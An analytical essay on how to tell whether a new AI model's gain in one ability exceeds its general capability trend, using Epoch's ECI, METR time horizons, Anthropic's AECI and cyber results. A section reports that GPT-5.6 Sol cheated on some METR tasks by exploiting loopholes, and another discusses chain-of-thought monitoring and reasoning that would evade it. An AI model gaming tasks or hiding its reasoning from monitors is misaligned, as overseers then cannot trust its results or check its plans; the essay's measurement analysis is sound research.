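A single scale fails more obviously when it includes people as well as models. Most people score nearly perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA, while many models do the reverse. A single score per test-taker cannot produce both orderings. To address this, analysts extended a Bayesian version of the ECI to four skill axes in August 2026. Alongside the models, they included nine human reference levels as test-takers, from the average person to committees of experts. The formula adds the four skills together using weights specific to each benchmark, so strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another, and then applies the usual S-curve.

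The analysts named the axes after the benchmarks that defined them:

- fluid intelligence, mainly abstract puzzles;
- scientific knowledge and reasoning, including GPQA and FrontierMath;
- agentic capabilities, which cover long tasks such as software projects;
- legacy question answering, mostly older and largely saturated tests.

The leading models were above every human level in scientific knowledge and reasoning, but below human experts in fluid intelligence.

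Estimating the extra dimensions requires more data than exist. Only 6% of the table was filled, and the average test-taker had about six scores with which to estimate four abilities. Repeated fits produced different axes until the analysts assumed both that experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill and that each release in a model family probably improves on the one before, by more if more time has passed between them.

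The second assumption complicates measuring excess gains, because when a new model has few scores on an axis, part of its estimated improvement comes from the assumption that it improved. Even with both assumptions, four of the ten fits placed the human levels and 18 older or smaller models differently on the agentic axis. The four-axis version predicted withheld scores much better than a single scale. However, the data included the human results, which a single scale fits worst, so the advantage may be smaller for models alone.

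The evidence for several dimensions is stronger on safety benchmarks. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 models with complete results on eight such benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variance in the models' estimated abilities, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. The researchers called the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. The correlation between refusal strictness and truthfulness was only 0.01. Statistical criteria gave conflicting results about the third factor, so the researchers regard only the existence of at least two dimensions as well established.

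Their results also show that an average correlation can hide how strongly benchmarks are related. A model scores higher on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench by refusing harmful requests, and higher on OR-Bench-Hard by answering harmless requests that look harmful. The first two benchmarks correlate at 0.89 with each other, but at between −0.67 and −0.77 with the third, so the mean of the three correlations is −0.18. When the researchers reversed the scoring of OR-Bench-Hard, so that a higher score meant stricter refusal on all three, the mean rose to 0.78.

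If a developer makes a model refuse more requests of every kind, its first two scores go up, its third goes down, and the unreversed average moves much less than any of them. An analyst who used that average as the general index would find an excess gain in refusing harmful requests, even though the model had only become stricter overall. The ECI seems safe from this error, since every benchmark had a positive weight on the first component in Epoch's analysis.

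### One ability, or many that rise together

According to Epoch's analysis, two different worlds would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and improving one does nothing for the others. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all the abilities at once. Real excess gains would be rare in the deep world, but in the contingent world any developer could produce one by changing its priorities.

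For many forecasts, it may not matter which explanation is correct. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan and colleagues, 2024) was an early example of forecasting from a few dimensions. It used about 100 public models and assumed that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn training compute into a small set of shared capabilities. According to Kearns, three components explained 97% of the variance in the paper's seven benchmarks, and the first alone explained about 80%. Ruan and colleagues could use simpler benchmarks to predict how well models such as GPT-4 would work as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps.

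Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, tested the idea on a much wider range of benchmarks. They collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with 23% of the table filled, then hid some of the scores and predicted them from the rest. Predictions based on two factors worked best, with a median error of 4.6 percentage points. They also predicted scores for 27 newer models, using only five of each model's own scores and data from before its release, with a median error of 4.8 points.

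That accuracy is good enough to decide whether a benchmark is worth running, the use Zeng and Papailiopoulos intended. It is less adequate for measuring excess gains. Half the errors are larger than the median, and near the top of the scale even 4.6 points is a lot. A model that scores 94.6% where the prediction is 90% has almost twice the expected odds of success. The best predictions also needed a second number for each model, which leaves some room for specialisation even in a study that favours few dimensions. Zhu's comparison supported a single number more strongly, since three dimensions predicted scores only slightly better than a plain average of benchmarks.

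None of this shows that general capability is one thing. Whatever the reason for past correlations, forecasts based on them work as long as developers keep improving the same mix of abilities. Krakauer distinguishes a general factor that merely summarises correlations from one that causes them, and lists several ways the first could arise without the second. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text, aim to make each new model better than its predecessors, and tune models to well-known benchmarks. People also design new benchmarks knowing what current models can do.

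The choice of benchmarks may also account for part of the general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten standard benchmarks, which it interprets partly as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. The first component explained only 39% of the variance in *CogBattery*, which used less common tests. The two studies used different models and methods, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the choice of tests. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) analysed answers to individual questions and found that one factor explained almost 70% of the variance, but up to three components were larger than chance would produce.

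Another explanation, from a thesis by Kearns, is that the general factor mostly reflects model size. Kearns analysed 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language problems. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance shared by the tasks. Model size, measured by the number of parameters, explained 47% of the differences between models on this factor. After adding size to the analysis and converting the scores to log-odds, Kearns found two large factors, with 41% and 36% of the shared variance, and concluded that the single dominant factor had been an illusion.

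The thesis's own results suggest that the change of scale split the dominant factor, rather than the addition of size. When Kearns converted the scores to log-odds without adding size, the two largest factors had 41% and 37%, and adding size barely changed the split. The tasks also remained correlated after Kearns removed the effect of size from each score, though the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Something other than size therefore makes a model better at many tasks at once. It could be a shared ability or just better training data, since models of the same size can be years apart.

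The choice of statistical model can change which abilities a language model appears to have. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a score counts as evidence of a capability only under some theory of what that capability is. They analysed the same results from seven open models using two theories in which each task requires certain skills. Under the first, poor scores on a movie-recommendation task could only mean weak social reasoning. The second added world knowledge as a separate skill, which accounted for much of the poor performance, and the estimates of social reasoning were markedly higher. An analyst looking for a gain in social reasoning could therefore get different answers from the same scores, depending on the theory. Jo and Wilson do not choose between the theories, and they treat whether language models have a single intelligence factor as a question that still needs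 testing.

The Epoch analysis treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and multi-step tasks and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. It cites developers' heavy spending on specialised training material for particular industries as stronger evidence, since this spending would be less necessary if abilities transferred freely. But that material could also be improving models broadly. If the contingent view is right, models will keep improving across the board only while developers can afford to work on every ability. If a developer cut back to a few fields, its models' general capability scores would no longer predict much about their performance in other fields.

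The author proposes testing this by building a benchmark for something unusual, keeping it out of the training data, and checking whether scores on it follow the general component. But outsiders can't easily tell what is unusual for a model, because they don't know what it was trained on. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which biases the sample of tests people hear about. Developers could run a more direct experiment by giving one copy of a model extra training in a single field and comparing it with an untouched copy in all the others. Those other fields would improve too if the general component is deep, but not if it is contingent.

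## Comparing trends over time

Developers who work on many abilities at once may still improve some faster than others. The simplest way to check is to plot an ability and the general index against release date, fit a line to each, and see whether one gets steeper when the other doesn't. This needs less data than regressing the ability on the index, because the two lines can use scores from different models. Most claims that a new model has "broken the trend" rely on such a plot, usually one that shows only the ability.

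### Above the trend but not above the prediction

The units are the same as in a regression: points for the index, and log-odds or the logarithm of a time horizon for the ability. If the ability follows the index, its pace is the product of two numbers:

rise in log-odds per year = slope × index points per year

The ability can therefore improve faster just because the index rises faster, with no change in the slope. Epoch AI measured gains of 6 index points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for the leading models since September 2024. On a hypothetical test where each index point adds 0.10 to the log-odds of success, the log-odds would rise by 0.6 a year at the slower pace and 1.4 at the faster one. A year after the pace changed, the leading model's log-odds would be 0.8 above the test's old trend, which more than doubles its odds of success. Its residual would still be zero, because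 the rise in the index accounts for the whole gain.

Three possible results for that year show how the two comparisons can disagree:

| Actual rise in log-odds | Compared with the test's old trend (0.6) | Compared with the index's prediction (1.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.4 above | 0.4 below |
| 1.4 | 0.8 above | Equal |
| 2.0 | 1.4 above | 0.6 above |

All three results are above trend, but only a rise of 2.0 is an excess gain. A model whose log-odds rose by 1.0 has set a record in this ability but has fallen behind in it relative to its general level.

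Analysts often express a gap from the trend as a lead in months, which is the gap divided by the old monthly pace. Leads can be compared even when the quantities have different units, such as a time horizon and an index. In the example, the index is 8 points above its old trend of 6 points a year, a lead of 16 months. The ability that rose by 1.4 is also 16 months ahead of its old trend. Subtracting the index's lead from the ability's lead gives a rough excess gain in months of progress, which is zero here. This assumes that the two moved together before the change.

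### How Epoch tested for a break

A bent line almost always fits past scores better than a straight one, because the bend lets it match more of the noise. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore compared curves by how well they predicted the scores of later models. Epoch's researchers chose eight curves, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a fixed date. For the ECI, they fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and measured how far its predictions were from the scores of the next six months. They then added one observation, fitted the curves again, and repeated this until the data ran out.

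They did this for four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics built from individual questions, and an index built from WeirdML. On the first three, the best predictions came from two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The jump is visible in Epoch AI's table of scores. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, scored 136.6 in September 2024, four points above that month's best non-reasoning model. At the old pace, four points took about eight months.

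The evidence that progress accelerated is stronger than the evidence for any particular rate. Epoch AI found that several other curves predicted nearly as well on each measure. Its earlier estimate of a 90% acceleration in April 2024 came from a curve that allowed one bend and no jump. Each curve gives a different result when the earlier trend is extended to 2026, so a new model's lead over that trend depends on which curve is used.

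Progress in mathematics sped up along with the general index. A recent model whose mathematics scores are far above the 2023 trend may therefore have gained no more in mathematics than its general capability score would predict. Overlapping benchmarks and shared anchors limit this comparison, as they do with Epoch's domain indices.

By contrast, a single straight line predicted WeirdML scores best, so performance on it kept its old pace while general capability accelerated. If that is right, models' WeirdML scores have been falling behind what their index values would once have predicted. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not aimed at WeirdML's unusual conditions, which allow a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. But the data include only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, too little to rule out a change in trend.

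The three measures that accelerated consist mostly of mathematics and programming. Computers can check answers in both fields automatically, which makes the fields convenient for reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for correct results. Epoch cautions that abilities that can't be checked this way may not have sped up as much. Such an ability could then appear to lag behind general capability when it is really lagging behind checkable tasks.

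The choice of models can also create a break in the trend. A developer that starts releasing models more often will seem to improve faster if every release counts equally. Epoch repeated its analysis on four versions of the data, including one that used straight lines between record scores to remove this effect. Its main conclusions held.

Changing the tasks can make a trend steeper even if the models stay the same. When METR revised its tasks, the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, a 22% faster pace. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. Comparing the new horizons with an unchanged index would have shown software ability improving faster than general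 capability.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the cyber trend

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete on their own. According to CyberScoop, it measures this as a time horizon at 80% reliability. METR usually uses a less strict 50%. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 "substantially exceeded both" trends. AISI said it was unclear whether this marked a new, faster trend.

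AISI also ran the models on simulated networks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Ten attempts per model are too few to show that one is better. Mythos Preview also completed a previously unsolved attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts.

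In the February trend, the cyber horizon doubled every 4.7 months, or about every 5.5 index points if the index rises 14 points a year. In the regressions on the index, METR's horizon for software tasks doubles about every 4.5 to 5.4 points. The horizon for hacking tasks could therefore have been rising with general capability much as the horizon for other software tasks did. Whether Mythos Preview departed from that pattern depends on how much its general capability had increased.

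Anthropic's own index, the AECI, showed a large jump. The AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, which summarizes the relevant part of the model's system card (the developer's report on a model's abilities and risks). To detect an acceleration, Anthropic split the AECI's history at an earlier model, fitted a line to each part, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. It did this with three different models as the split point.

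The leads implied by the ratios are closer together than the ratios themselves, which ranged from 1.86 to 4.28 and make the result look very unstable. If the two lines meet at the break, the lead is the difference between their slopes multiplied by the time since the break. This gives the distance above the old line on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced the model.

| Model at the break | Slope before (points a year) | Slope after (points a year) | Ratio | Lead over the old trend |
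|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 | 6.2 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 | 3.8 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 | 6.6 months |

The ratio is as high as 4.28 mainly because the calculation places the whole jump within two months. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on the model's release, takes its title from this ratio, since two months at 4.28 times the old pace equals more than eight months of progress. In the essay, scores read off Anthropic's chart give a smaller jump, from about 153 for Opus 4.6 to about 161 for Mythos Preview, which would have taken about six months at the old pace. The essay suggests that errors in reading the chart may explain the difference. Another possible reason is that a line fitted to many models need not pass through Opus 4.6's own score.

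The AECI value for Mythos Preview is uncertain. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model, and Anthropic found that the model's strengths looked larger or smaller under different reasonable selections of benchmarks.

On Epoch's separate index for cyber tasks, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. Subtracting the general leads in the table leaves a cyber-specific lead of between 0.4 and 3.2 months. Since the 90% interval for the cyber lead ran from 3 to 13 months, none of these cyber-specific leads is clearly different from zero. On Anthropic's index, most of the gain in hacking could have come from the model's general improvement.

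Critics of the alarm over Mythos Preview judged its general capability differently. Because the model had no public ECI value, the technology writer Ramez Naam converted the AECI values to the public ECI scale and plotted them with models from other developers. Marcus cited Naam's graph in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* and wrote that the model was "not actually far off trend". If its general capability was exactly on trend, there is no general lead to subtract, and the entire seven-month lead in cyber ability was specific to cyber tasks.

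The two charts seem to contradict each other because they compare the model with different past trends, one its developer's and the other the industry's. A model can be far above its developer's trend but close to the industry's if the developer had been behind the industry. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* presents the charts as separate pieces of evidence about the model, but a reader commented that both use the same AECI data, and that Naam only changed the scale to show OpenAI's and Google's models alongside Anthropic's.

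Converting Mythos Preview's score to the public index supports that reading. Opus 4.6 scored about 153 on the AECI and 155 on the public index. If a point is about the same size on both scales, Mythos Preview's 161 on the AECI becomes about 163 on the public index. The public record was 158.6 in early March 2026, and at 14 points a year the leading models should have reached about 160 by 7 April. Mythos Preview would then have been about three points, or just under three months, ahead of the industry. Three points is also about the usual error of a single index value, so "not far off trend" is fair. But this conversion is rough, and Naam's may have errors too. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Naam used a Claude model to do the conversion, and that most of the values matched the public ones but the one for Claude 3 Opus did not.

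The industry trend is a better comparison for the seven-month lead than Anthropic's own index, because Epoch measured that lead against cyber scores from several developers. About four months remain after subtracting the model's lead in general capability, or all seven if its general capability was exactly on trend. Anthropic's index would be the right comparison for testing whether Anthropic's models had gained more in hacking than in general capability, but that would also require a cyber trend for Anthropic's models alone.

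GPT-5.5 is easier to assess because it has a public value on the general capability index. Epoch AI's table lists it at 158.7, which is 2.2 points above GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released seven weeks earlier. That rise is only slightly larger than the 1.9 points the general trend predicts for the period, yet GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend in Epoch's cyber index. This looks more like a cyber-specific gain than the Mythos Preview result does, although the lead is smaller. The evidence is still modest because the error in GPT-5.5's general index value equals about two months of progress.

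### Abilities that rise more slowly

An ability can also fall behind general capability. Developers can read a reasoning model's written steps, called its chain of thought (CoT), to check for dangerous plans. A model that can reason at length without writing anything down would be harder to monitor. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff measured how well models do without a chain of thought.

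Ward and colleagues tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks in subjects including mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and tool use. They used prompts and output restrictions to stop the models from reasoning in writing before answering. They measured each question's difficulty by the average time a person needs to solve it with a calculator, pencil and paper. Some of these times came from existing data or small trials with people, and Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest. The researchers then used METR's method to estimate each model's time horizon.

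GPT-5.5's horizon without written reasoning was about three minutes. Across the 14 models, this horizon doubled every 373 days, compared with 182 days for METR's software tasks, on which models may reason in writing. The two trends separated after GPT-4. The researchers attribute this to most of the progress since then coming from written reasoning rather than from what a model can work out before it writes anything.

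The difference between the doubling times is uncertain because the 95% interval for the 373 days runs from 167 to 691 days, which includes METR's 182. The researchers measured difficulty a second way, as the fewest tokens (pieces of text) that OpenAI's o3-mini needed to reason to a correct answer. On this measure the horizon doubled every 437 days, with a narrower interval of 341 to 571. That supports slow growth, but in a unit that METR doesn't use. The result also held when the researchers left out any one model, and the doubling time in individual subjects ranged from 246 to 387 days.

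Ward and colleagues compare their trend with METR's horizon, not with a capability index, but public scores allow a rough comparison with one. The ECI rose by 32.5 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The horizon without written reasoning doubled every 373 days, or about three times in that period, which works out to one doubling for roughly every 11 index points. METR's horizon took about half as many points to double.

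A slow doubling could mean that this ability has always risen gradually with general capability, so it doesn't by itself show that models have fallen below a prediction. If models were really lagging, they would gain less per index point than before. Suppose the horizon kept doubling yearly while the index's growth rose from 6 to 14 points a year. Each doubling would have taken about 6 points before the change and about 14 after it. Reasoning models would then have a negative excess gain in unwritten reasoning, because their index values rose partly through a skill that the test forbids. But with only 14 models spread over seven years, it is hard to tell whether the horizon kept to one pace. The restrictions may also hold back recent models more than older ones, because forced short answers are unusual for models trained to reason at length.

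Progress on real work may also lag. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts of time horizons, including some that extend METR's chart using ECI scores, with OpenAI's data on its internal research tasks. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's models completed with 80% success grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work, which automatically marked benchmarks tend to leave out. Staff may also have given the models harder and vaguer jobs as the models improved, which would hold down the measured horizon even if ability was keeping up with the forecasts.

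### Did each developer have its own break?

An industry-wide trend can hide differences between developers. On 5 November 2026, METR published a report on the pace of progress at Anthropic, after working with the company's internal data and staff from August to October. The data included three internal models more capable than any Anthropic had released. METR's main statistical finding was that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes the result as a line that suddenly becomes about twice as steep. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.)

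Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a ratio of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi writes that the results from public models alone could also be explained by a single step up at Mythos Preview, with the same pace before and after it. Thezvi thinks the internal models' scores rule this out.

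Some evidence had supported a single step in April. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* described Mythos Preview as a likely outlier, perhaps because Anthropic had used more computing power than usual to train it.

METR's ratio alone can't show whether progress jumped once or sped up lastingly. Suppose Mythos Preview put Anthropic six months ahead and progress then returned to its old pace. By October 2026, the company would have made 18 months of progress in a year, 1.5 times the old pace. A line fitted to all the models in that year could give a ratio of up to about 1.8, because a step in the middle makes the line steeper. A ratio of 1.9 with an interval down to 1.5 is therefore compatible with one large step. The order and spacing of the later scores would better distinguish the two,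 but for the internal models the public has to rely on METR's chart and judgement.

In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist argued that the trends for OpenAI and Anthropic each had one break, at different dates. In a rough check using Epoch AI's public scores, one break in September 2024 describes OpenAI's public models well. OpenAI's best score rose by only about 2 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4o in August 2024. The first reasoning models then raised it by more than seven points within weeks. A line fitted to OpenAI's record scores from then until April 2026 rises by 14 points a year, and no model is much more than two points from it.

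Anthropic's scores, by contrast, were already rising by about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. A line through its record scores from Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5, in June 2026, rises by about 19 points a year, or 1.4 times as fast. Without Fable 5, the later pace drops to 16 points a year, only 1.2 times the earlier one. Public scores up to June are therefore tentative evidence of a second, later break for Anthropic, but that evidence depends heavily on Fable 5.

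The ratio also depends on the earlier period used for comparison. METR acknowledges that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later acceleration. Epoch's table includes a similarly slow stretch shortly before the proposed break. In the seven months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's best score rose at a rate of less than 9 points a year. An analyst who treated that rate as normal would find that Anthropic's pace had since more than doubled, even on public scores.

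METR also attributed most of the current acceleration, about 80% by its uncertain estimate, to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. It ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. Outsiders can't check this attribution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

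If developers' trends change pace separately, a trend pooled across developers can show false excess gains. Suppose Anthropic's pace of general improvement has nearly doubled while OpenAI's has not changed. Anthropic's newer models will then rise above the industry's old trend in hacking, mathematics and most other fields, even if their relative strengths stay the same. Comparing each developer's results in a field with that developer's general index values over the same period avoids this error, but leaves few models for fitting each trend line.

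## Checks on tasks, test settings and the choice of index

A new model can also appear to gain more in one ability than in general capability because of the way it was tested. Before crediting the model with this extra gain, an analyst can check whether it remains after changing the software around the model, the scoring rule, the tasks or the general capability index. Some of these changes affect a score more than a year of progress does.

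### One model, two harnesses

A harness is the software around a model during a test. It provides the model's tools and memory and sets the number of attempts. In September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, the interactive version, with two harnesses on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness that favours no developer and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's working memory.

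The odds of success are 1.7 in the first case and 999 in the second, a gap of about nine doublings (between 8.6 and 10.2, because the 99.9% is rounded). On the OTIS competition problems, the odds doubled only 6.5 times between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which came out 14 months apart. If an analyst predicted Astra's score from models that had used the standard harness, most of the difference between the prediction and the actual 99.9% would probably come from the harness.

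ARC Prize treats the standard figure as the one to compare across models, and it is also the right one for calculating an excess gain. But even a shared harness can put some models at a disadvantage. If a recent model has learned to keep notes while it works, a harness with nowhere to put them will hold it back more than it would an older model that never kept any. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could do something dangerous should give more weight to the higher figure, because an attacker would use whichever harness worked best.

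Published results often omit the settings. According to *Frontier Lag*, only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models disclose whether the researchers had reasoning switched on, and only 2.2% of abstracts do. To illustrate how much weak settings could lower results in total, the paper starts from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compounds the losses from a series of poorer choices, and ends with about 12% of the original capability. A poorer harness alone leaves 53%. But that figure compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one harness with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet in another, so some of the loss comes from the change of model, as the paper acknowledges. An excess gain also mixes the effects of model and harness if the old and new scores come from different harnesses.

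### Runs in which the model cheated

METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol is 11.3 hours if METR counts every run in which the model cheated as a failure, and more than 270 hours if it counts them all as successes. Cheating here means finding a way to pass without doing the task as intended. The two figures differ by a factor of at least 24, or 4.6 doublings.

Whether GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon exceeds the one predicted from its ECI depends on the scoring rule. The model had an ECI of about 162 in September, and extending the line fitted earlier to ten recent models predicts a horizon of about 14 hours at that level. The model's measured horizon is slightly below this prediction under the strict rule and 19 times the prediction under the lenient rule. The horizon under the lenient rule is also an extrapolation, because METR's longest task takes 30 hours.

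The strict rule, which scores a cheating run as zero, can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. The lenient rule counts the run as a success, which treats finding a loophole as the software skill that METR set out to measure. If newer models cheat more often than older ones, the strict rule will make progress look slower than it is and the lenient rule will make it look faster. One way to narrow the gap between the two results is to rerun the affected tasks with the loophole closed.

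### Perfect scores

An analyst who works in log-odds has to record a perfect score as something lower. Recording it as 99% gives log-odds of 4.6, while 99.9% gives 6.9. If the estimate uses only one benchmark, that difference of 2.3 corresponds to 11 index points on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, and 29 points on one with WeirdML's slope of 0.08.

The data rarely show which choice is better. On a benchmark with 50 questions, a model that gets 94% of such questions right in the long run has about a 5% chance of a perfect score. Its true log-odds of a correct answer would be 2.8, far below either recorded value.

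Before fitting the index, Epoch AI lowers any score above 99.9% to 99.9% and raises any score below 0.1% to 0.1%. It then assumes that a model's scores scatter around its expected score in a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1. Because this allows for noise, a perfect score does not pull the estimated expected score all the way up to 99.9%. Suppose the scatter on a benchmark has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points at the midpoint. A recorded 99.9% is then most likely to come from a model whose expected score is 98.8%, and a recorded 99% from a model whose expected score is 97.4%. These expected scores are 0.8 apart in log-odds, or about four index points at a slope of 0.21, whereas the recorded scores taken at face value would be 11 index points apart.

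Most models have many other scores, which dilute the effect further. The clipping limit still has more influence than its size suggests, because the beta distribution's likelihood depends on the log-odds of the recorded score. If a model that should score 95% on a benchmark gets everything right, recording 99.9% instead of 99% raises its capability estimate about as much as changing a middling score from 50% to 60% would on a benchmark with the same slope and noise. Epoch uses a least-squares fit for its mathematics and software indices. In that kind of fit, the change near the top would have only about a sixtieth of the effect of the ten-point change, since it alters the score by less than one percentage point.

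This may be why Tim H, who reported in November 2026 that the index is sensitive to how Epoch clips perfect scores, tied the problem to the new Bayesian version. The post, on the forum LessWrong, shows no comments from Epoch or anyone else.

A higher clipping limit increases a model's excess if the model has a perfect score on the narrow benchmark, but shrinks it if the perfect scores are on the other benchmarks in the index, because the higher limit then raises the model's index value and therefore its predicted score. Epoch requires each model to have four scores between 10% and 90%, which ensures some informative results but doesn't limit the number of perfect scores. An analyst can refit the index with limits of 99%, 99.9% and 99.99%, and distrust any excess that depends on the limit chosen.

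### What correct answers still reveal

Models that answer every question on a benchmark correctly get the same score, but they may reach their answers in different ways. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), from LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and other institutions, tested whether transcripts of correct answers show which models are more capable.

The researchers simulated saturation using older results. They grouped models by half-year of release and, for each group, found the three most capable models from the previous half-year. A question counted as saturated if all three had answered it correctly. The researchers then estimated each newer model's capability using only its correct transcripts on those questions, with the earlier models as a reference. To check the estimates, they fitted an item response model to the harder questions, which they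 had held out.

The researchers compared four ways of reading the transcripts. The first used simple properties such as length, the second converted the text into numbers that represent its content, the third had a language model grade each transcript separately, and the fourth had a language model compare pairs of transcripts and judge which showed more capability. As a baseline, they estimated each new model's capability as the average of the earlier models', which is the best one can do if all the scores are perfect.

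| Field | Squared error of the baseline | Squared error of pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| Programming | 2.14 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 |
| All four | 1.37 | 0.26 |

Pairwise comparison cut the average squared error across 16 models by a factor of 5.3. The square root of that average fell from about 1.2 units on the capability scale to 0.5. The other methods had errors between 0.86 and 1.01, and overall none was significantly better than the baseline. When the researchers tested each field separately, even pairwise comparison showed a statistically significant improvement only in programming and cybersecurity.

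Much of the information was in the models' written reasoning. Without that reasoning, the error rose from 0.18 to 0.62 in programming and from 0.27 to 0.94 in science. This is a problem for outsiders, since developers of closed models usually keep the full reasoning private. But in a programming test with the reasoning hidden, pairwise comparison still beat the baseline on all six closed models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its errors also didn't grow as the new models pulled further ahead of the earlier ones, unlike those of the other methods.

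The method failed on the first reasoning models, however. It underestimated the mathematical capability of the five that came out in early 2025 by between 2.1 and 3.0 units. The squared error was 6.20, compared with 0.24 for three ordinary models from the same half-year. Removing the written reasoning from the transcripts only roughly halved the error, so the judge's unfamiliarity with that text can't be the only cause. These models had made a sudden gain in mathematics, and an analyst who relied on their transcripts would have missed it. The method in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* can therefore track models of a familiar kind, but it is much less dependable when a new training method has changed how models work, which is also when a real excess gain is most likely.

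### Looking for the tasks behind an excess

When a model does unusually well on a benchmark, it is useful to know which tasks are responsible. A popular explanation for uneven abilities is that models are best at software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas. METR has suggested a similar explanation for why models do better on the MirrorCode benchmark than on METR's main suite. MirrorCode's tasks have precise specifications that a model can check its work against, and developers may already train on similar tasks.

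A preregistered analysis of METR's main suite tested explanations of this kind. GPT-5.4 entered each task's environment and labeled the task on about 25 properties, most of them yes-or-no, including whether a model could easily check its score, whether the task resembled typical training material, and whether it required a new approach. The analyst then calculated each model's residual on each task, which is the difference between its actual success rate and the rate its time-horizon curve predicts for a task of that length. For the final measure, the analyst averaged the residuals of four models, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex.

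The analyst had named the three most promising properties in advance, which guards against a chance match among the 25. All three had small effects with wide confidence intervals, and one effect was in the opposite direction to the one expected. Only one property in the wider set was significant in the expected direction: whether a model could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew. It was barely significant, and on only one of three measures. Calculating the residuals another way made little difference.

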